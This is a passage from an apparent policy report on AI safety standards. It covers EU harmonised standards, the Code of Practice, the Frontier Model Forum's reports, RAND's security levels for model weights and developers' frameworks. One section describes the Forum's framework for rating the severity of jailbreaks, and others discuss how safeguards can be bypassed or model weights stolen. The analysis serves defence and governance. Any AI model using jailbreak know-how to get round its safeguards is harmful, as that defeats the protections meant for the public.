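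The European Commission described some of the problems in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards related to one another.

JTC 21 couldn't simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the most obvious international standard, either. The Commission concluded that it was unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's. The timing of the first request probably added work, since the committee had to start from a law that politicians were still negotiating.

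EU legislators responded by postponing the legal deadlines. When the Commission proposed the change, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Council and the European Parliament adopted the law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026. The rules for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, moved by sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved by twelve months to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

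The Omnibus did not give frontier developers a similar delay. Their duties already applied, with the Code as the main way to show compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If it did so at the end of 2026 and the committee worked at the same pace as before, the first would appear in the spring of 2030. Work on frontier models could go faster, because the law is now settled and the committee can start from the Code's text, or more slowly, because the science of testing these models is less mature than quality management.

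After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission must check it against the Act and cite it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, before the standard creates a presumption of compliance. A provider that wants to rely on the October standard should look for that citation first.

### Free access to harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are more open to public scrutiny than most other formal standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case after the Commission refused to give them copies of several harmonised standards. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that the standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them (C-588/21 P).

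The ruling matters for anyone who wants to check a company's conduct against a standard the company cites. ISO charges for ISO/IEC 42001, even if a developer has publicly promised to follow it. But if the EU adopts a harmonised standard for frontier models and cites it in the Official Journal, people will be able to request the text from the Commission.

The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no right under the ruling to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argues that it must withhold such material if releasing it would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, unless there is an overriding public interest. Interested parties can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, which comes late in the process.

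The Code raises no such problem, because anyone can read the final text for free.

### The Code and the five tests

The Code is not a formal consensus standard. The table compares the way it was made with the five tests.

| Test | How the Code does |
|---|---|
| Openness | Largely passes: people from industry, universities and civil society took part |
| Balance | Partly passes: independent experts held the pen, but no rule limited the influence of any one interest |
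| Due process | Partly passes: there were published drafts and several rounds of feedback, but the chairs decided how to resolve conflicts |
| Appeal | Fails: participants could not take the chairs' decisions to an impartial body |
| Consensus | Fails: the chairs did not need general agreement to finish the text |

The drafting of the Code resembled NIST's consultations on AI 800-1 more than the work of an ISO committee. Unlike with NIST's guidance, companies then had to decide publicly whether to sign. Their signatures are evidence of what the industry accepts, but they don't make up for the lack of a vote, since civil society groups had no equivalent way to accept or reject the text.

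This could help a developer that wants to cite the Code in California. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter. They make up much of the frontier industry, so a developer could argue that the chapter's practices are industry-consensus best practices. The argument is reasonable for specific commitments, such as defining measurable risk tiers. But companies may have signed to reduce their legal risk in Europe without agreeing that every practice is the best available, and at least one major American developer refused to sign.

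### Objections from industry and civil society

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Some of the Code's wording supports the first complaint, since a company can't know in advance exactly what the AI Office will consider state of the art. The Commission says that the Code is voluntary and that companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways. This answers the complaint about going too far better than the one about uncertainty, because a company that uses its own method has even less guidance on whether it will be accepted.

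In a statement published with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, although the chapter was meant for only a few providers. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for providers to show that a model is not at the frontier. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases.

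Civil society groups have worried that a code can cover less than the law. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman investigated possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including in energy reporting. In October 2026, she closed an inquiry into models' energy consumption and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

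The dispute over JTC 21 has been sharper. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent, except for information in the official minutes.

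The Commission replied that writing technical standards requires people who know the industry, and that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to the committee would exclude employees of AI companies. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The EU helps fund four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work, and all four follow the committee.

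The need for technical expertise is a good reason to let company employees take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them. The survey doesn't show whether the committee is balanced, because an independent expert may be a consultant with a technology company as a client. The complainant wanted the public to know about such ties. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics on the committee's membership.

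In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). JTC 21 has votes, a public enquiry and published rules that the Code's drafters lacked. But if outsiders can't see which interests its experts represent, they can't check whether the committee meets the test of balance.

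## The Frontier Model Forum's shared practices

Leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, fund it and supply its board, so its experts' ties to the industry are clear. Its publications are the most literal candidates for California's "industry-consensus best practices", because they set out what developers have agreed among themselves.

### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, which records no other new members up to September 2026. If that record is complete, xAI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members, although xAI and Mistral AI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code.

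In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three conditions for joining. A company had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It needed a safety record, including published guidelines on evaluating risks, a review process that could delay or suspend a deployment, and support for third-party evaluations. It also had to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. The first condition excluded groups such as biosecurity institutes and consumer organizations.

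The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates, the first of which is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, and says that it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

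The Frontier Model Forum's founders originally planned to involve outsiders. The Forum's *Our purpose* (2023) promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In September 2024, its *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board as a future plan, but two years later the page no longer mentioned one.

### How the Forum writes its documents

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs, which usually introduce a single subject, and five technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles.

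Frontier Model Forum staff based the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on public literature and input from safety experts across the Forum. The Forum's technical reports also draw on members' experts and outside publications. There appears to be no published rule on who approves the final text or what happens if a member objects. Readers can email comments, but only after publication.

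The Forum's documents also overlap with government guidance. The Forum commented on the first draft of NIST's AI 800-1 in September 2024, then used the second draft as a source for its report on capability assessments in April 2025. A developer that cites both AI 800-1 and the Forum's report is therefore not citing two independent authorities.

### What the technical reports ask of developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help untrained people make a biological weapon:

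1. In a relative capability assessment, it compares the model's scores on biology tests with those of an earlier model that it judged safe. Most of the tests are automated, so this takes days.
2. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that holds novices back, such as laboratory work, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying.
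3. In a threat simulation assessment, novices attempt a safe imitation of the process, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model helps.

A developer can stop after the first or second step if the results show that the risk is low enough. But the Forum doesn't require this order, or even these methods. It calls the report a "snapshot of current practices" and says that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid. It also acknowledges that there was no established consensus on how to turn simulation results into an estimate of real-world risk. Developers need such an estimate to justify a threshold by the likelihood of harm, as the Oxford researchers recommend.

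The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards into five types:

- Capability limits: developers filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a trained model forget it.
- Behavioural training: they train the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Detection: automated systems, sometimes backed by human reviewers, flag or block misuse.
- Access controls: developers verify users, release models in stages and restrict what the models can do.
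- Support for outside defences: they share information about threats or help to improve protections such as screening orders for DNA.

This report also mostly lists what members use or are researching, and the Forum writes that "other equally valid approaches exist". The Forum acknowledges weaknesses. For example, a small amount of further training may restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove. The Forum does directly advise developers to combine data filtering with other safeguards.

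The Forum published a report, *Third-Party Assessments*, in August 2025. The two earlier reports make outside testing optional. Developers "may" hire outside specialists to help with capability assessments, and outside testers are one of several options for checking safeguards, along with the company's own staff. The Forum's membership conditions are firmer, requiring a company to provide evidence that it supports third-party evaluations. But a member could support them in general and still release a particular model without one, which the EU Code would allow only if an exception applied.

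The wording of the reports gives some idea of how widely developers have adopted each practice.

| Practice | How common it is, in the Forum's words | Strength as evidence of industry consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for building models and assessing them | "Most frontier model developers" | Fairly strong |
| Giving testers at least as much access as a likely attacker | "Many developers" | Moderate |
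| Writing a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate | "Some developers" | Weak |
| Analysing how failures could arise from interactions between parts of a system | "Not yet common practice" | None |

A developer that cites a whole report as industry consensus hides differences in how common the report's practices are. Citing a particular practice and saying how common it is would be more accurate.

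The Frontier Model Forum made a stronger claim in February 2026, six weeks after California's law took effect, when it wrote that its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* highlighted "emerging industry consensus" on the main cyber thresholds, how to test for them and how to reduce the risks. The Forum based this on discussions among its members' own experts, and the word "emerging" leaves it unclear how much they had agreed on.

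### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Forum published something closer to a standard, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It rates jailbreaks (ways of getting an AI model to ignore its safeguards) that could help with cyberattacks. According to Business Standard, it gives developers and security researchers a common way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

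The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. The table summarises Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models or tools | Gives an attacker roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
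| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Adding them together gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and maximum for that rating.

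Two hypothetical jailbreaks show why these limits are necessary. The first scores three for capability gain and one on each of the other three measures, for a total of six out of twelve. The second scores zero for capability gain and three on each of the others, for a total of nine. A simple total would rank the second as more serious, although it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. The developer should still address a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, but ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to deal with it.

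The baseline for capability gain moves as models and tools improve. In July, Anthropic illustrated this in its own draft scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated highly. Finding it with a model today adds no capability, because every security scanner already detects it.

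This makes sense for deciding what to fix first but causes a problem for developers that want to cite the framework. Suppose a company promises to fix every jailbreak that rates "high" or "critical" under Version 1.0 within seven days. The reference is to a specific version, so the text can't change, but the promise covers less as other companies' models improve. It could also cover less if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers could use that one instead. The company could at least record which models and tools it used as the baseline for each rating.

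Anthropic's draft closely resembled the Forum's framework, with four nearly identical factors and a moving baseline. Unlike the Forum's framework, it treated the total as a minimum that assessors could raise but not lower. Anthropic hoped to turn the draft into an agreed standard, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all members of the Forum, were helping to write it. Tom's Hardware noticed the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed to the Forum's version. If it did, its draft became an industry proposal in about four months.

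The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. A developer could accurately say it is trying out Version 1.0, but it shouldn't yet cite the framework as accepted practice.

### Whose agreement counts

The Forum's procedures fall well short of the five tests. They do worst on the test of balance, because company representatives hold every seat on the Forum's board, whereas ANSI customarily allows a single interest no more than a third of the seats on a safety committee. The Forum also appears to offer no appeal to anyone impartial.

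The rating framework is stronger on openness and due process than the technical reports are, because the Forum published the text and a deadline for comments before asking anyone to rely on it. But the Forum still decides what to do with the comments. Its members may well have reached a consensus among themselves, but outsiders can't confirm that without a record of votes or objections.

Guide 2's definition of consensus covers all the interests concerned, and several groups outside the Forum have a stake in how companies rate jailbreaks, including other developers, businesses that attackers might target, and the independent researchers who find many of the flaws. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a group of researchers calls for changes to how people report jailbreaks. One of them had worked on a study that found tens to hundreds of broadly effective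 jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A low rating could delay a company's response to a report like theirs. If such researchers persistently opposed the moving baseline on substantial grounds, there might be no consensus in Guide 2's sense, even if every Forum member was satisfied.

California's wording is narrower, since "industry-consensus" suggests that only the industry has to agree. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the public has no vote in the Forum, but it does matter that some developers aren't members. The Forum's reports are good evidence of what its members accept but weaker evidence of what the whole industry accepts. A developer can avoid overstating the consensus by writing that "most members of the Frontier Model Forum" follow a practice, if that is true.

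### A floor or a ceiling

The Forum's technical reports mostly describe a range of options rather than a minimum that every developer should meet. A company that checks its safeguards using only its own staff and one that also hires two outside laboratories can both accurately say that they use a method in the Forum's reports.

Such a description could even become an upper limit on what companies do. If a safety team asks for a costly simulation, its managers may reply that the industry's own report describes simpler tests as sufficient for many models. The Forum doesn't intend this, and its report includes some methods that few companies use yet. But if a court or an auditor uses the report as the measure of good practice, a company gains little legal protection by doing more.

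The non-profit FAR.AI has shown how common practice can become a minimum requirement. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which defines attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. If a model fails, someone can break its safeguards with publicly documented techniques that other frontier developers already defend against. FAR.AI notes that passing doesn't make a model secure. The standard didn't go through a consensus process, but it gives companies a specific test that their models can pass or fail.

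### Self-interest, competition law and cost

The most obvious objection to the Forum's role is that its members are describing good practice for themselves. They have an incentive to include what they already do and leave out anything that would delay a profitable release. The membership conditions reduce this risk somewhat by excluding companies with no safety process, but existing members still have reason to avoid expensive new duties.

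Competition law limits how far the Forum can go toward binding rules. If its members agreed to withhold every model that passed a certain biology test, a customer or an excluded competitor might argue that they were illegally restricting supply. The Forum would also struggle to qualify for the protection that AMTSO claimed under the 2004 Act, which depends on the five tests. Publishing a list of members' practices is legally safer than agreeing on requirements, which could be one reason the reports use "may" so often.

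Practices can also become common because they are quick and easy to carry out. Relative capability assessments take days, while threat simulations are, in the Forum's words, "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model. Yet the Forum considers simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available. If a practice counts as consensus only when nearly everyone follows it, relative assessments will qualify long before simulations do. A relative assessment may be enough for a model that is clearly weaker than one already on the market, but relying on it is a problem when a model goes beyond anything anyone has tested.

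Defenders of the Forum can reply that most of the expertise is inside the companies. Company staff know how the safeguards work, have access to the least protected versions of the models and see how attackers behave. This is a convincing reason for them to write the first draft of a standard, but not for them to decide its final content. They could contribute this knowledge to the INCITS project, or to a new body such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

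Speed is a better argument, at least for the rating framework. If companies waited three years for a formal standard on jailbreaks, each would keep using its own scale, and a government receiving reports from several of them could not easily compare the results. A provisional scale that everyone can criticise is more useful, as long as developers describe it as provisional.

### Independent authors and best practice

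People outside the companies can also write best-practice documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) covers "model specs", the documents in which developers describe how they intend their models to behave. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 9 November, the same month that the Frontier Model Forum, a separate organisation, published its rating framework. According to the paper, developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs. It offers a way of classifying them, advice on writing and implementing them, and a list of eight open problems.

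The Frontier Model Forum mostly starts from what its members already do or are researching. The Safe AI Forum's paper can recommend a practice on its merits, even if no developer follows it yet. The word "best" in the paper's title is a judgement of merit, and "international" doesn't make the paper an international standard. Its advice would become best practice in the EU Code's sense only once the leading providers accepted it.

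Suppose an independent paper recommends that developers test their models against their specs and publish the results. If two of ten developers do so, the practice isn't industry consensus, even if the recommendation is excellent. If eight do so a year later, a developer could cite the paper to explain why it adopted the practice, and the other companies' published results to show that the industry accepts the practice.

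## RAND's security levels for model weights

The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of protection against the theft of model weights. By the end of 2025, at least two developers had referred to RAND's work in their frameworks, and the EU Code's drafters had cited the 2024 report as relevant guidance. However, no standards body had approved the levels, and RAND says its detailed recommendations are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

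### What a thief gains

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the product of the developer's spending on computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and can run the model for less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), RAND estimates. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure its developers chose before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

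Theft also defeats many of the other safeguards in a safety framework. A developer can check users' identities, filter their requests and monitor for misuse because it controls the computers that run the model. A thief can run the model without any of these checks, and the developer can't recall the copy. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

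RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. The files can take up terabytes, so a developer has a reasonable chance of noticing if someone copies them, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. The levels don't cover the theft of training data or source code, or misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for techniques and know-how.

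### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
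| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
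| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have every measure from SL1 and SL2. A system at any of the first four levels should "likely" stop the attackers that level covers. For SL5, RAND requires only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most of the attackers covered. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and wrote that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

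RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to the report's methodology chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources.
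2. They listed 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and looked for evidence that someone had used each one in practice.
3. They asked the experts how feasible each method was for each group, on a scale from 1 to 5, and revised the scores after feedback and workshops.
4. They assigned defences to levels according to those scores.

For example, if a method scores 1 for the three weakest groups and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it belongs in SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that one failed defence wouldn't expose the weights.

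The scores are not strict averages, because some experts gave only comments or ranges. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, and it disregarded estimates that contradicted known cases. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that cites SL2 can therefore claim more expert agreement than one that cites SL4.

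### Which frameworks use the levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that eleven deal with the security of model weights. Google DeepMind uses numbered levels "in line with the RAND framework". In version 3.0 of its framework, it recommends SL2 for its first thresholds in biology, cyberattacks and manipulation, and SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate that research, but says the whole field must adopt that level. Magic, which develops AI for programming, bases its planned security measures on RAND's recommendations.

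In the passages that METR quotes, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 describe security in their own terms. Some of these terms are close to RAND's. Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is almost the definition of SL3. G42, an Emirati company, has its own numbered levels, but its level 3 is meant to resist determined attempts with state support, while RAND's SL3 covers criminals and insiders. "Security level 3" in a framework could therefore refer to either standard unless the framework specifies which.

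Anthropic's newer policies use RAND's scale differently. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that in version 3.0, from February 2026, the company argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. GovAI mentions a RAND level as an example. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic named SL4 when recommending protection against insiders across the industry, which is weaker than committing to reach SL4 whatever competitors do.

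The EU Code's Commitment 6, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models and physical infrastructure. Signatories must plan for insiders and small hacking groups, which resemble the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, but the Code cites RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

METR goes further in its example framework, which developers can copy or adapt. It wrote the August 2025 version with the EU Code in mind and revised it in November to cover California's law as well. In August it proposed the "RAND SL3 security goal" for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, and "RAND SL3 standards" for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. In November it strengthened the weapons proposal to "independent assurance" that security meets SL3, and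 added a higher cyber threshold, for which it proposed SL4.

In a document written for a hypothetical developer, METR lists RAND's report among the sources for "industry-consensus best practices", the term used in California's law. This is evidence of how one organisation interprets the law, but METR says the document doesn't represent its own recommendations. METR also notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these thresholds or safeguards, and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

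### Goals, measures and verification

A company that says it "follows RAND SL3" could mean any of these things:

| Claim | What it tells the reader | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our goal is SL3" | The company plans for criminal groups and insiders | Evidence that it ignores these attackers |
| "We have implemented the SL3 benchmark" | It has the measures listed for SL1 to SL3 | A missing measure |
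| "An outside assessor has confirmed that we meet SL3" | Someone independent has checked | No such check, or one that covered only part of the company |

Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the first claim. The company uses the levels for "goals/principles" and expects the measures needed to reach them to change substantially. This makes sense because attackers improve. RAND scored the methods by their feasibility at the time and expected the benchmarks to need corrections. The 2024 measures might no longer stop the attackers they were chosen for, so a company that adopts the goal has to keep its measures up to date.

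The disadvantage of a goal is that outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met it. If nobody has reported a theft, the company may have good security, or it may have failed to notice one. RAND notes that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. A single theft also doesn't prove the company's claim false, because "likely" allows for some successful attacks.

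An assessor can check the measures more easily, but a company could reasonably depart from the list, because RAND expects companies to adapt the benchmarks and accepts that they may achieve similar protection in other ways. RAND also warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another. A company that replaces a measure should therefore explain which attack the measure was meant to stop and how the replacement stops it.

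Independent verification is the weakest part of current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that the frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". RAND's 2024 report includes no certification scheme, so a company that wants outside confirmation has to agree with an assessor on what to examine and what counts as passing.

### Security standards with assessors

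Several older security standards have established assessors. One is ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for an information security management system. As with ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers audit companies against it, and each company chooses its own controls after assessing its risks.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. Customers usually receive the report under a confidentiality agreement, so the public may know only that it exists.

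NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, written mainly for US federal systems. It has no certificate of its own, but FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, uses its controls and has independent assessors.

RAND built on this kind of work. Its SL3 benchmark includes NIST SP 800-171 (a shorter set of requirements for organisations that handle sensitive government information) or an equivalent, and its SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP's standards for high-impact systems. But each is only one entry in a long list, because RAND wanted measures designed to prevent the theft of weights.

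Suppose Company C has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its training computers and a Type 2 SOC 2 report with no exceptions. It lets 400 researchers open its best model's weight files. Each researcher has a manager's approval and logs in with a hardware key, and the company reviews the access list every three months. The auditors check a sample of the approvals and reviews and find no problems.

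Company C could still miss SL3. A disgruntled researcher already has permission to open the files, so checking approvals does little to stop them from making a copy. RAND's benchmark requires staff to work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. It also requires automated detection of unusual activity, an insider-threat programme and a second independent layer of security. If Company C considered insiders in its risk assessment and accepted the risk, it could lack all of these and keep its certificate.

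Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces can help, because they let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Company C might therefore reach SL3 without cutting access to a few dozen people, but it would have to change how its researchers work.

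The certificate and the SOC 2 report are still worth having because, unlike a bare claim to SL3, they show that someone outside the company has checked whether it follows its own procedures. A developer could ask its existing auditors to also examine its SL3 measures, and could then publish the scope and conclusions of that review.

### Four ways to enforce security

RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues later examined who might carry out such checks across the industry in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025). They interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and studied seven US security regimes, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. Federal agencies and industry consortia had set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

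The successful regimes shared four features: a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. RAND's levels provide a draft of the security requirements but none of the other three.

Mitch and colleagues propose three compliance regimes for AI, and a fourth approach based on voluntary cooperation. The table summarises their ratings.

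| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside assessment before selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
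| Industry certification | A consortium certifies companies, lists them publicly and can withdraw certificates | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, with access to government intelligence, security testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Of the four regimes, only the government-enforced one explicitly requires protection against nation states. The government would test developers' defences itself and could suspend their operations. Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI, so a developer with no government customers could ignore it. If its requirements were too strict, developers that do have government customers might choose to give up federal contracts.

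Industry certification has a similar problem, since a consortium that sets a demanding standard may have few members. But developers know which measures are practical, and they might take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The researchers envisage several kinds of stakeholder making decisions by consensus, with a committee to handle disputes. Such a body could do well on the five tests and still adopt weaker requirements than a regulator would impose.

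These ratings are judgements about hypothetical regimes, based on case studies and interviews. The researchers don't recommend a single regime for every situation, arguing that the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become. Compulsory inspections are easier to justify if stolen weights could contribute to a catastrophe than if the main loss would be the developer's investment, which the company already has a strong reason to protect.

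### The levels and the five tests

RAND's 2024 report does poorly as a formal consensus standard:

- Openness: RAND chose whom to interview, and there was no general right to take part.
- Balance: RAND consulted people from government and industry, but 14 of the 32 worked for frontier developers, more than ANSI's customary limit of a third. The interviewees had no votes, so this measures only whom RAND heard from.
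- Due process: RAND published its method, its interview questions and an interim report, and had two peer reviewers. The researchers decided how to resolve conflicting advice.
- Appeal: the report describes no impartial process for an expert who objected to the outcome.
- Consensus: RAND says that not all the experts support all of its conclusions, though it does describe the main disagreements.

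Wide citation can't fix these procedural failings, because a developer that adopts the levels in 2026 doesn't give a biosecurity expert a say in what RAND wrote in 2024. It can be evidence that companies find the scale useful, but that evidence is still limited. Two of the companies in METR's comparison clearly draw on RAND, and several others have similar ideas about attackers without using its levels.

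Organizations that use RAND's scale may still disagree about how much security a model needs. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for its first threshold on biological and other weapons, while METR's example framework calls for SL3 at a broadly similar point. A developer could reasonably cite RAND's levels as a common way to describe security, but would need separate evidence to claim an industry consensus on the level a particular model requires.

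## What developers' published frameworks cite

The frameworks that developers have published for California and the EU cite some standards and guidance more firmly than others. OpenAI and xAI name ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but neither company promises to conform to them. Companies make stronger claims about information security, where standards with independent auditors already existed.

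### The passages that answer California's clause

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic doesn't name any standards in its announcement. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy will remain separate and voluntary, and will reflect what the company thinks best practices should be, even where these differ from the law.

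OpenAI also keeps two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter is its compliance framework under California's law and the public summary of the safety and security framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. The company doesn't present it as a response to California's law, so Google may address the clause elsewhere. xAI's framework (2026) took effect on 30 June, replacing a version from 30 December 2025 in which xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the Californian law.

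The table lists the main references in the three 2026 documents.

| Developer | Documents named | Wording | Edition given | Mapping or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on risk management | ISO 42001, NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "informed by" | No | None |
| OpenAI, on risk management | METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, unnamed "industry best practices" | "draws on" | No | None |
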